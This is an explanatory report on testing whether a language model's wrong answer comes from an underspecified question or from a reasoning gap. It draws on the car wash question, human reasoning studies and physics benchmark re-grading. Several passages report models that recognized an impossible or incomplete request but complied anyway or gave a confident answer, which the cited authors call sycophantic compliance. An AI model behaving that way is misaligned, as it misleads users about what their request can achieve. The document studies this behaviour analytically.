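# Unstated assumption or reasoning gap: testing a language model's wrong answer by clarifying the question

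## What a wrong answer can mean

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a great deal of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. These models can solve hard problems in mathematics and programming and still get some very easy questions wrong, and the wrong answer alone is not enough to tell why. The question may have left something out, and the model may have filled the gap differently from the person asking. The model may also have missed an inference that any reader would make, or have no grasp of the concept involved. A simple test is to ask again with the missing piece written into the question. A right answer then suggests that the problem was the gap in the question, and another wrong answer suggests that it lies in the model, but both conclusions are less certain than they seem.

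### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user posting as Kévin (@knowmadd) told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

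The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. This requirement is an *unstated assumption*, something the answer depends on that the question does not say. More specifically, it is a *hidden constraint*, an unstated fact that rules out the obvious answer. Walking is the obvious answer because people do walk 50 meters. In the raw results published by Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service, models gave nearly the same reasons for walking: the distance is short, walking saves fuel, and there is no parking to find.

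In the best-known test of the car wash question, Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose between "drive" and "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On a single attempt, 11 models chose driving, the correct answer. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose driving.

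Models also often fail similar questions that don't involve car washes. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on five questions of the same type. One asked whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asked whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore with a boat that needs repair. Average accuracy on the five questions was 40%.

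Newer models do better on the original question, but not reliably. When Opper polled seven models from around the middle of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, all seven chose driving. But GPT-5.5 chose walking in another Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*. In two other Opper runs, Claude Opus 4.7 chose walking both times, while GPT-5.5 chose driving once and walking once.

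A right answer from a recent model is also hard to interpret, since the question is now famous. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says the example no longer works because models have learned it. New questions avoid this problem. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot succeed as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues kept the items that a strong model had failed, so the figure doesn't estimate how often models go wrong in ordinary use. It does show that models still fail in this way even though the original question is well known.

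### Four explanations

The first possibility is that "walk" is a reasonable answer to an *underspecified question*, one whose text and common knowledge together allow more than one right answer. If the owner left the car at the car wash that morning, for example, walking is correct. Some defenders of the models argued roughly this; IBM quotes one who called the example "stupid and unclear". The reply is that ordinary readers do not treat the car's location as open. *The Car Wash Test*, an essay on the question, appeals to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume the defaults when a speaker mentions nothing unusual. Here the defaults are that the user has the car with them, that it runs, and that they want to get it washed at the nearby car wash. Readers who fill in such defaults and conclude that the car must make the trip are making a *bridging inference*,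 a step they supply without being asked.

The answers give little support to the explanation that the model assumed the car was already at the car wash. Jo sorted the failures of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that about 70% considered only distance, while roughly another 20% also mentioned fuel and the environment. If the model had assumed the car was already there, we would expect its answers to rely on that, but these don't mention it. In one odd case, Claude Opus 4.5 advised Wunderlich to walk over and then drive the car through the wash, which is consistent with that assumption but equally consistent with confused reasoning.

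A second explanation is that common knowledge settles the question and the model has that knowledge but did not apply it. Tang takes this view, arguing that recommending a walk for short distances is correct so often that models do it even when they should not. Tang infers this from which categories of question were hardest, without testing the knowledge separately. Models whose answers varied between runs provide better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in four of Wunderlich's ten runs, and in one correct run it wrote that the car needs to be at the car wash to be washed. It could hardly have written that without access to the fact, so in the six wrong runs the fact was available but unused.

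Alternatively, the model may lack the concept, or may know each of the relevant facts but be unable to combine them. Wunderlich interprets the results of the 33 models that never chose driving in roughly this way, writing that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them". It is hard to believe that any large model lacks the concept of a car wash, since the texts they learn from are full of cars and car washes. A failure to combine the facts is more plausible, particularly in small models. The explanation deserves more weight when the concept is rarer or the inference longer, as in an engineering problem that depends on a physical limit.

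The fourth explanation is that the model sometimes writes the constraint down but gives an answer that ignores it. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but chose walking. Jo puts about one failure in ten in this category. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's experiment, scored mentioning the constraint separately from recommending driving. In one condition, which buried a set of reasoning instructions inside a longer prompt, 7 of 20 answers mentioned that the car must be at the wash, but only 2 of those 7 recommended driving. Another 4 recommended driving without mentioning the constraint. The sample was small and pattern-matching software did the scoring, so the exact counts are not very reliable.

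Wu and colleagues found the same split on a larger scale. GLM-5.1 recognized the problem but complied with the impossible request on 44.0% of items, and recognized it and declined on 27.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the problem but complied on 13.5%. Wu and colleagues call this sycophantic compliance, meaning that the model goes along with the user despite what it has just written. The term implies a motive, but the model could also return to the calculation simply because most of the prompt is about it.

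### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the question now includes the sentence "My car is in the driveway at home." This sentence is a *clarification*, meaning added text that states an assumption without giving the answer. *Recovery* means that the model's answer changes from "walk" to "drive", or that the share of correct answers rises over many attempts.

| Explanation of "walk" | Prediction once the question places the car at home |
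|---|---|
| The question was open, and the model took the car to be at the car wash | Recovery, because the text now excludes that reading |
| The model had the knowledge and did not apply it | Recovery if the added sentence brings the car into play; none if the short distance still dominates |
| The model lacks the concept or cannot make the inference | No recovery, unless the added text does the inferring |
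| The model noticed the problem and reported something else | Either result, depending on what kept the problem out of the answer |

Under every explanation in the table, the model can correct its answer once the question is clarified, and under all but the first it can also repeat "walk". The test is therefore better at ruling out an explanation than at identifying the right one. If the question says the car is in the driveway and the model still recommends walking, either that answer did not come from a belief that the car was already at the car wash, or the model ignored the clarification.

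Jo's experiment is close to this version. With no instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials. When Jo added a user profile before the question, describing a woman at home with her Honda Civic in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20. A mistaken belief about where the car was cannot easily explain the other 14 answers. The six correct answers are harder to interpret, because the profile may have ruled out another reading of the question or may only have made the car more prominent, and either could produce the same answer.

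Jo also followed every failure with a challenge: "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model then recommended driving in all 14 of the remaining failures and in 19 of the 20 failures from the trials without instructions. Jo concedes that the challenge is leading, and with only two options, any doubt about walking points to driving. A model that could not make the inference might therefore change its answer too, so these reversals may not show that the model had the knowledge all along.

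Wu and colleagues tried to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge. They took the cases in which four models had recognized a problem and complied anyway, and asked again in three ways: with a mild hint to check feasibility, with the problem stated outright, and with a bare question about the relevant fact, without the original task. The last two turned more than 90% of the answers into correct refusals for all four models. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models suppressed knowledge they had. That is convincing for these cases, but the conclusion was nearly settled before the follow-up, since the models had already stated the problem. The follow-up left out the answers that showed no sign of recognition, which made up between 28.6% and 60.0% of items, depending on the model. Either missing or unused knowledge could still explain those answers.

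Right answers are ambiguous too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model treating driving as the safe choice will recommend driving to the car wash without considering where the car is. All ten models in their main comparison sometimes kept to the cautious option after an edit removed the reason for it.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists face a similar problem when they test people, and since the linguist Noam Chomsky's work of 1965 they have distinguished *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, the display of that ability on a particular occasion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models, where neither passing nor failing one test establishes whether a model has an ability. It gives the example of a child who fails a test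 about another person's false belief because she does not understand the wording of the question. A model's performance can likewise suffer from the format of the prompt or from limits on the form of the answer. For example, a model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct completion than to the wrong one.

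The car wash results support this. GLM-4.7 failed Wunderlich's single attempt but succeeded in six of ten further runs, so anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that it couldn't answer the question. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single attempt by arguing that walking burns calories, that producing food uses energy, and that driving 50 meters therefore pollutes less. It then failed all ten further runs, giving the same argument each time but concluding "walk".

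A model that fails ten times out of ten may still be able to reach the correct answer. Wunderlich describes that answer as out of reach for 33 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Jo challenged Claude Sonnet 4.5, it changed its answer in 19 of 20 cases. The challenge may have been leading, but it didn't state that the car had to be at the car wash. "Out of reach" is therefore too strong for this model, though it may be accurate for the other 32.

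This distinction can make a claim about a model's ability untestable, because someone determined to defend the claim can attribute every failure to performance. To keep the claim testable, a defender has to name what interfered and predict that the model will succeed without it, on a version of the question that still requires the model to make the inference. People disagree about whether success that appears only after such help shows that the model has the ability. The opposite mistake is to hold models to a standard that people would not meet either, which van Duijn and colleagues, following Millière and Rathkopf, discuss as part of anthropocentric bias. For example, more than a quarter of Wunderlich's human respondents chose walking, but few would conclude that those people do not know what a car wash is for.

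## The same test on human reasoners

Psychologists faced this problem with people long before language models existed. Someone who draws a conclusion that does not follow from the stated premises may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from other premises.

### Faulty logic or changed premises

In *On the relation between logic and thinking*, Mary Henle (1962) argued that people who seem illogical have often added a premise, dropped one, or changed the meaning of one, and that their conclusion follows from the premises they actually used.

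Suppose someone reads that some of the guests are vegetarians and concludes that some are not. Logicians call this inference invalid because they use "some" to mean "at least one", so all the guests could be vegetarians. But a writer who knew that all the guests were vegetarians would normally say "all". A reader who therefore takes "some" to mean "some but not all" has drawn a valid conclusion from a changed premise.

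Henle's explanation fits this case well, but like an appeal to performance, it could excuse any error, because every wrong conclusion follows from some premise, even if that premise is just the conclusion itself. Larsen made the same objection in 1977 to psychologists who credited young children with hidden abilities. In a passage quoted in Cara's *Modeling the child's development of cardinality* (1990), Larsen wrote that such claims are unfalsifiable because "there are always other factors involved in any experiment".

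An experimenter can answer the objection by wording the question so that people can't easily substitute the suspected premise. The experiments in *"At Least One" Problem with "Some" Formal Reasoning Paradigms* did this for words such as "some". When the wording spelled out the logical meaning, people gave more logically correct answers and fewer that relied on the conversational meaning. This held for inferences from a single statement and for syllogisms, in which a conclusion has to follow from two premises. The paper concludes that the conversational reading explains some aspects of the errors people make with syllogisms. This supports Henle, but it doesn't show that every error is a misreading.

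### Rewording the Linda problem

In the most famous case, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. That answer cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. They named this error the conjunction fallacy.

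A defender of the undergraduates could reply, as Henle would, that "Linda is a bank teller" might seem to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist when it appears next to the longer statement. The popular answer would then break no rule of probability.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this reading in two ways. They first asked a new group to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, reasoning that people who rate statements separately have no need to treat them as mutually exclusive. The error rate hardly changed. They then changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". This wording explicitly ruled out the suspected reading, and the error rate fell to 57%.

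| Version of the Linda problem | People | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate both statements | 119 | 82% |
| Rate both, with "whether or not" in the shorter one | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 | 56% |
| Rate both in the original wording (graduate students who had taken statistics) | 64 | 36% |

The 57% should be compared with the 82%, because both groups used the rating scale. The 25-point difference gives only a rough idea of how much of the error came from misreading and how much from bad reasoning. When separate groups rated the three statements, the averages were 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for the "whether or not" version and 4.5 for "feminist bank teller". The first two statements describe the same possibilities, but mentioning feminism, which suits Linda, made the second seem more likely.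 Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this boost rather than from ruling out the misreading. But Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that some people took "whether or not" to hint at a weak feminist leaning, in which case misreading still caused part of the remaining 57%.

Still, if people had gone wrong only because they took "bank teller" to exclude feminists, most of them should have stopped once the question said otherwise, and more than half did not. The graduate students saw the original wording and made less than half as many errors as the undergraduates. A difference in knowledge of probability explains this more easily than a difference in how they read the sentence, although a statistics course may also teach people to read such sentences literally.

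Tversky and Kahneman also checked how people had read a question by asking them, instead of rewording it. In one study, practicing physicians ranked patients' possible symptoms by how likely they were. One patient was a woman with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Afterward, 62 of them answered a question about what they had assumed, and 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among others, not the only one. This is good evidence against the misreading, though the instructions had already said that a patient could have several of the conditions, so some physicians may just have repeated the instructions.

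A tennis problem avoided this weakness. Of 93 people asked about a possible Wimbledon final, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". Another 56 people marked which statements fitted each of several made-up match results. Almost all counted a match that Borg won after losing the first set as one in which he lost the first set, so they understood the shorter statement as intended. A third approach is to show each group only one of the statements. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that people who never see the longer statement cannot take the shorter one to exclude it.

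Tversky and Kahneman argued that people got it wrong because they judged how well each statement matched the description of Linda. Interviews afterwards suggested that most had noticed that one statement included the other but had not seen why that should determine their answer. One subject accepted the rule and explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." This resembles the case of a chat assistant that has the fact about where the car must be but still bases its answer on the short distance. The human error isn't quite a failure to use knowledge, though, because when Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students an argument from the rule and an argument from Linda's resemblance to a feminist, 65% found the second more convincing.

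### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Research on children raised the opposite worry, that changing the question could lead children who lacked the ability to answer correctly. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested whether children understand that moving objects does not change their number. An experimenter lays out two matching rows of counters, the child agrees that they have the same number, and the experimenter spreads one row out and asks again. Preschoolers typically say that the longer row now has more. According to Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), no one seriously questions that children do this, but researchers dispute how to interpret it.

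In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson proposed that the experimenter's behavior misleads the child. An adult who deliberately lengthens a row and then asks which has more seems to be asking about length. So they had a "naughty teddy bear" escape from its box and mess up the row instead. The question, the counters and the final arrangement stayed much the same, but the experimenter no longer seemed to draw attention to length.

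In a doctoral thesis on how children come to understand number, Cara reports results for 80 children who did both versions. With two equal rows, 54 (67.5%) answered correctly after the bear intervened and 33 (41.25%) after the experimenter did. Across four tasks, which also covered unequal rows and judgments of length, the averages were 71.9% and 33.7%. Answering one version also affected how children answered the other. In the bear version with equal rows, 80% of the children who did that version first were right, against 55% of those who began with the standard one.

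Later experiments mostly confirmed that the bear helps, though sometimes by less. Light, Buckingham and Robbins (whose 1979 study Cara also describes) found about 30% correct with the bear and 17.5% without. They worried that the children knew the experimenter was moving the bear. In a second experiment, they had two children prepare for a game with equal amounts of pasta shells. The experimenter then pretended to notice that one container had a dangerously chipped edge and poured its contents into a wider one. In this version, 70% said the amounts were still equal, against 5% in the standard version.

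These results show that the standard task underestimates what many children can do. It is less clear whether the children who pass the new task have the ability that Piaget meant. Neilson, Dockrell and McKechnie tested 128 children in 1983 and got 80% correct with the bear and 34% without. They then counted an answer as correct only if the child also gave a suitable reason, such as that nothing had been added or taken away. The score with the bear dropped to 25%, and the difference between the two versions disappeared. Parrat-Dayan and Bovet had found something similar a year earlier. Many of the children who justified their answers pointed to how the counters had been at the start, or put them back in matching pairs, which Piaget regarded as a more primitive step than understanding that the number stays the same.

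McGarrigle and Donaldson had deliberately not asked for reasons, because a longer conversation with the experimenter could influence the child. Requiring reasons may also miss four-year-olds who understand something but can't explain it. But that problem should affect both versions, and requiring reasons removed far more right answers from the bear version than from the standard one.

A simpler way for a child to pass all four tasks for the wrong reason is to repeat the answer given before the bear appeared. This works even when the rows are unequal, because the correct answer never changes. To detect it, the experiment would need to include trials in which the bear removes a counter and so changes the correct answer.

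Larsen's objection applies here too. Different researchers had attributed the same failures to poor memory and attention, weak counting skills, and misunderstanding the experimenter, and under each explanation the child could still have a hidden ability. Cara prefers to treat success with the bear as a level of understanding in its own right, enough for some situations but not yet for others. On that view, it's a mistake to ask which version reveals the child's true ability. Her view seems to fit the children who passed only with the bear better, but it loses the sharp distinction between a child who lacks the concept and one who misunderstood the question.

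### From children to language models

Developmental psychologists use the term *task demands* for the extra difficulties in a test, such as remembering instructions or working out what the question means. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to 13 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They tested four abilities, each with a more demanding and a less demanding method, to see whether the extra demands hurt small models more than large ones.

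| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method | Smaller gap in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (completing a pattern of digits) | The model writes the answer | Researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to listed answers | Yes |
| Reflective reasoning (problems with a tempting wrong answer) | The model writes the answer | Researchers compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | No significant change |
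| Word prediction (the last word of a passage) | The prompt asks which word comes next | Researchers read off the word's probability after the passage itself | Yes |
| Grammaticality judgment | The prompt asks which of two sentences is more correct | Researchers compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes, but only just statistically significant |

In one of the reflective problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. The larger models strongly favored tempting answers of this kind, even when they only had to rank the two. Ranking is a less demanding method, but it doesn't help a model that favors the wrong answer.

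Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. The less demanding methods gave better results earlier in training. Someone using only the harder method would have concluded that the ability developed later, much as Piaget's critics say he did with children.

Chance may explain part of the pattern. A model that picks at random from a short list of answers will sometimes be right, while one that writes random answers almost never will. Small models could therefore show a large gap between the two methods on the digit patterns without any hidden ability. The word and grammar tests are better evidence that the demanding method hides ability, because each test scores both methods in the same way.

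Hu and Frank distinguish lowering the demands of a test from making it easier. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas turning the sum into a story about apples adds a demand other than arithmetic. A clarification should likewise remove an obstacle to the inference but leave the model to make the inference. But Hu and Frank varied how the model had to answer and did not supply any missing premise, so their experiment provides little evidence about Henle's explanation. Their models were also small by current standards, and none had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

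More recent work on language models has changed the text of the question. In 2026, Wu and colleagues repeated their impossible requests with the problem stated outright, using the same method as Tversky and Kahneman with "whether or not". Li and colleagues edited out the reason for the cautious answer, which is equivalent to having the bear steal a counter.

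## Checking whether the question itself is open

Rewording a question reveals something about the reasoner's mistake only if the original question had one right answer. If the question was open, the "wrong" answer may have been reasonable, and a different answer after the rewording may show only that the reasoner used the new information. So before asking a model again, the tester has to decide whether the original text and common knowledge settle the answer.

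Asking again with a clarification can't replace checking whether the original question was open. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives an example in which a problem asked for a total in dollars but gave no price. When the question began with the irrelevant words "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that nobody could work out the total. When it began with an invented price of $3 each, the model multiplied by 14 and answered $42. That is a sensible response to a sentence beginning "Given that", but it means a clarification can supply one of several possible readings and get the expected answer without any sign that the original question was open.

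### When the premises do not settle the answer

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, give a formal condition for an open question. They collected 1,178 exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese, then made 842 incomplete versions by deleting something the answer depended on, such as an interest-rate assumption or the accounting standard that applied. If P₁ to Pₙ are the premises of a complete question and C is its answer, then

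P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ ⊨ C

The symbol ⊨ means "entails": C is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. Let R be the premises left after the deletion. Dai and colleagues require that at least one coherent situation fits R, so that the question still makes sense, and that different situations fitting R lead to different answers. The remaining premises then no longer entail the reference answer, which is the one in the answer key:

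R ⊭ C_ref

A model can still give the reference answer, but only by making an assumption that happens to lead there. Accuracy on such questions therefore measures how often the model's default assumption matches the answer key. This would explain why, after the deletions, GPT-5.1-mini's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 89.0% in English and fell from 80.8% to 68.5% in Chinese. The rise is odd because removing necessary information should not make a model better at finance. However, the incomplete set was smaller than the complete one, so some of the change may come from which questions were in it.

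One item asked what an auditor should do after discovering a material misstatement caused by fraud, without naming the auditing standard. In English, GPT-5.1-mini chose two of the four listed measures, which matched the answer key. In Chinese, it chose all four and was marked wrong. According to Dai and colleagues, the model answered the English version by silently assuming that a particular international standard applied, without detecting that the question omitted the standard.

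Applied literally, this condition would make almost all everyday questions open. The stated premises of the car wash question do not include that the car is somewhere other than the car wash, so they do not entail "drive". To fit ordinary questions, the condition has to include common knowledge, K, alongside the stated premises. A question is then open if R and K together allow different answers. K has to include the defaults that readers fill in, as well as firm facts.

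What belongs in K depends on the audience, and people can disagree about it. Someone taking a Chinese accountancy exam would probably assume that Chinese auditing standards apply, which might settle the audit question for that person. An accountant who works under several sets of standards would not have that default.

### One question, two defensible numbers

In *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving*, Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a homework problem about a driver who is going 10 miles per hour and has left a coffee cup on the roof of the car. The driver wants to know how long to take to stop so that the cup stays on.

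Only friction slows the cup. The greatest deceleration friction can provide is μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ, the coefficient of friction, describes how well the cup grips the roof. The shortest safe stopping time is therefore

t = v / (μg)

where v is the starting speed, 4.47 m/s. The problem does not give μ. According to Wang and colleagues, typical values for ceramic or metal on metal lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With μ = 0.4 the answer is 1.14 seconds, and with μ = 0.6 it is 0.76 seconds. Both are defensible, although the driver wants to be sure the cup stays on, which is a reason to prefer the longer time.

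An open question can still have wrong answers. On its first attempt, ChatGPT in effect assumed that μ was 1, which gives 0.46 seconds. Wang and colleagues marked this wrong because a cup on a car roof does not grip that well. On a later attempt it assumed that μ was 0.6, which gives 0.76 seconds, and they accepted the answer. The answer key should contain a range, because a key with only 0.76 seconds would exclude an equally well-reasoned answer that assumed μ was 0.4.

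### Re-grading physics answers

Unclear questions and faulty answer keys can account for most of a strong model's apparent errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined six physics benchmarks (standard sets of questions with answer keys). From four of them, they took all the sampled questions on which the benchmark's own grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, which came to 250 of 502.

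Physics PhD students then read each question, the answer key, the model's response and an AI's preliminary review. They first decided whether the question was well posed and the key was correct. If either was defective, they recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise, they decided whether the model was wrong or the grader had rejected a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Question or key at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
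|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 (57.2%) | 95 (38.0%) | 12 (4.8%) |

One defective question asked for an electron's time of flight, with three options, but gave no distance, speed or timing data. The model answered that the information was insufficient, and the benchmark marked it wrong because the answer key gave 33 nanoseconds. The key for another question, about the apparent angles between stars, contained an arithmetic mistake. A typical grader error involved the tension in a rope around three balls. The model's answer, P/(3√6), equals the key's √6P/18, but the grading software compared their form and gave no credit.

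Some errors remained after the corrections. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6-Sol applied a rule about the fragments' center of mass to the places where they landed. The rule holds at a single instant, but the fragments can land at different times, so the argument needed an extra assumption that the problem did not supply. The question was sound, so this was the model's error, and it made the same one in all four attempts.

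Ansari and colleagues counted a missing assumption as a flaw in the question only if the answer depended on it and readers could not infer it unambiguously from the text. In one flawed question, the answer was the lowest energy of a magnetic system to three decimal places. Physicists use two conventions for writing the formula, which give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert fixed the question by writing out the formula. By the same rule, the car wash question is sound, because readers can infer where the car is.

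The figure of 143 includes wrong answer keys as well as open questions. The labels are also uncertain. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed about 56, and a third review settled each disagreement. In 22 of the 56, the students disagreed about whether the model was at fault. Even if the third review had found the model at fault in all 22, the total would have been at most 34 of the 250 cases.

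A more serious limitation is that the students checked only answers that had been marked wrong. Some of the 252 accepted answers may also have been to open questions where the model's default assumption happened to match the key, as in *RealFin*. Removing only the questions that the model failed corrects for its bad luck but still counts any points it got by good luck. On HLE-Physics, dropping the 86 defective questions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%. If it had scored nothing on those 86, dropping them would by itself have raised the score to about 82%.

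The review of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, avoids this bias because experts checked 56 of its 70 questions whether or not the model had failed them. The official answers were not public, so the experts worked out their own. They found 21 defective questions, repaired 19 and dropped two. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 82.6% on the original wording of the 56 questions and 87.5% on the final 54. Its published score on all 70 had been 32.3%, so most of the rise from the published score came from how the answers were graded. The small gain from repairing the wording suggests that the model usually filled the gaps the same way the experts did.

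### Physics problems with missing data

The coffee cup problem comes from an early study of how a language model handles missing information. Between May and August 2023, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, 40 homework problems from an engineering physics course. It solved 10 of the 16 problems that gave all the necessary data (62.5%) and 2 of the 24 that did not (8.3%). If ChatGPT asked for more information, the researchers told it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

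Wang and colleagues' analysis of the errors does not support attributing the whole difference to the missing data. ChatGPT failed 22 of the 24 underspecified problems, and bad assumptions about missing values explain at most eight of those failures. If it had solved those eight, it would have scored 10 out of 24, still well below its score on the complete problems. ChatGPT more often failed because it misunderstood the physical situation, for example by choosing the wrong pivot point for a dresser tipping over. The study had no complete versions of the 24 problems for comparison, so the underspecified problems may have been harder in other ways.

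One problem gave enough information to infer a value that ChatGPT guessed wrongly. It described a sea duck that floats with about 20% of its body under water. ChatGPT listed the duck's density as missing information, then guessed 950 kg/m³, close to the density of seawater. But a floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the duck's density must be about one-fifth that of seawater. Someone who accepted ChatGPT's list of missing information would have wrongly concluded that the question left the density open.

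The 2023 results are now out of date for complete problems. In *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (2025), Bralin and Rebello tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 408 problems from a standard physics textbook. It answered 94% of them correctly on all five attempts. Their follow-up, *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026), found that the later o4-mini averaged 96% on problems without images.

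Neither study reran the 24 underspecified problems, so neither shows how far the 8.3% would have risen. Textbook problems are also common in training data. *OpenEstimate* (2025) provides newer evidence on filling in missing values. It asked leading models to estimate statistics they were unlikely to have memorized, and their estimates were often no better than ones based on a few real observations. This suggests that guessing a sensible value remained difficult after fully specified physics problems had become easy, though the statistics were much more obscure than the friction of a coffee cup.

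### Solving a problem and noticing a gap

A model that can solve the complete version of a problem may not detect when a necessary fact is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this by removing one such fact from logic, planning and arithmetic problems. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many are left. The model has to choose from a list the question that would supply the missing fact, which here is how many eggs she had at the start.

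They use "underspecified" more narrowly than this report does, for problems that are clear but lack a fact. They call a problem ambiguous if its wording can be read in several ways, each with its own answer. The cup problem is underspecified in their sense, while the question with two conventions for the energy formula is closer to ambiguous. Both are open, but the cup problem needs a value and the energy question needs clearer wording.

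The best models chose the right question for more than 90% of the arithmetic word problems but less than half of the logic and planning problems. To test whether weak reasoning explained the failures, Li, Kim and Wang restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. This filtering barely changed the scores on the logic problems. GPT-4o chose the right question 27.4% of the time both before and after it.

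The logic result is weaker than it looks, because the completed problems had true-or-false answers and a model had to solve only one completed version to pass. Even Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model tested, passed on 1,101 of 1,150 problems, and guessing may have helped. The planning problems were a stricter test because the model had to produce a sequence of moves. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed on 4,273 of 7,500 and chose the right question for 53.8% of those, compared with 47.3% overall. Being able to solve the complete problem seems to help, but the model still did not choose the right question for nearly half of the problems it passed.

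The models also rarely answered "not sure" when given that option. Li, Kim and Wang tested them on a mix of complete and incomplete planning problems. Although 41.8% of the problems lacked a necessary fact, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o chose "not sure" between 0.7% and 4.6% of the time without instructions to reason step by step.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, removed the list of options and recorded whether models asked for information on their own. One of their problems is to find how many square tiles 60 centimeters wide are needed for a living room 6 meters long. The room takes 10 tiles along its length, but the total depends on its width, which isn't given. A room 3.6 meters wide needs 60 tiles, and a square room needs 100.

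Five reasoning models requested information on around 25% of incomplete problems, and on about 50% when instructed to ask if they needed to.

The clearest evidence that solving a problem and noticing a missing premise are separate abilities comes from two models that different developers trained from Qwen3-8B-Base. On problems from one source, the official reasoning version solved 97.5% of the complete ones and asked for information on 51.6% of those with a missing premise. Huang and colleagues trained the other version on examples that included requests for information, and it solved 73.4% and asked on 78.4%. The comparison was not controlled, because the official version had much more training of other kinds, but it shows that the model better at solving can be worse at asking.

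Models do not always ask about a gap they notice. Huang and colleagues could read the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. When these models failed to ask about a missing premise, they recognized the need to ask in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. In about three-quarters of cases, their reasoning tried to deal with the gap, often by assuming a value. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found the same problem in more recent models, which often noticed that information was missing but gave a definite answer anyway.

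A confident answer is poor evidence that a question is complete. In tests of product recommendations, *RPCBench* (2026) found that models detected the problem in only 10% of underspecified requests, compared with 63% to 77% for other kinds of flaw, such as requirements that the available data could not support. A model may also object to a question without identifying what is wrong with it. In *RealFin*, GPT-OSS-120B chose "none of the above" for 89.1% of the English questions on which that was correct, but identified the missing premise in only 20.7%.

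### Checks to make before asking again

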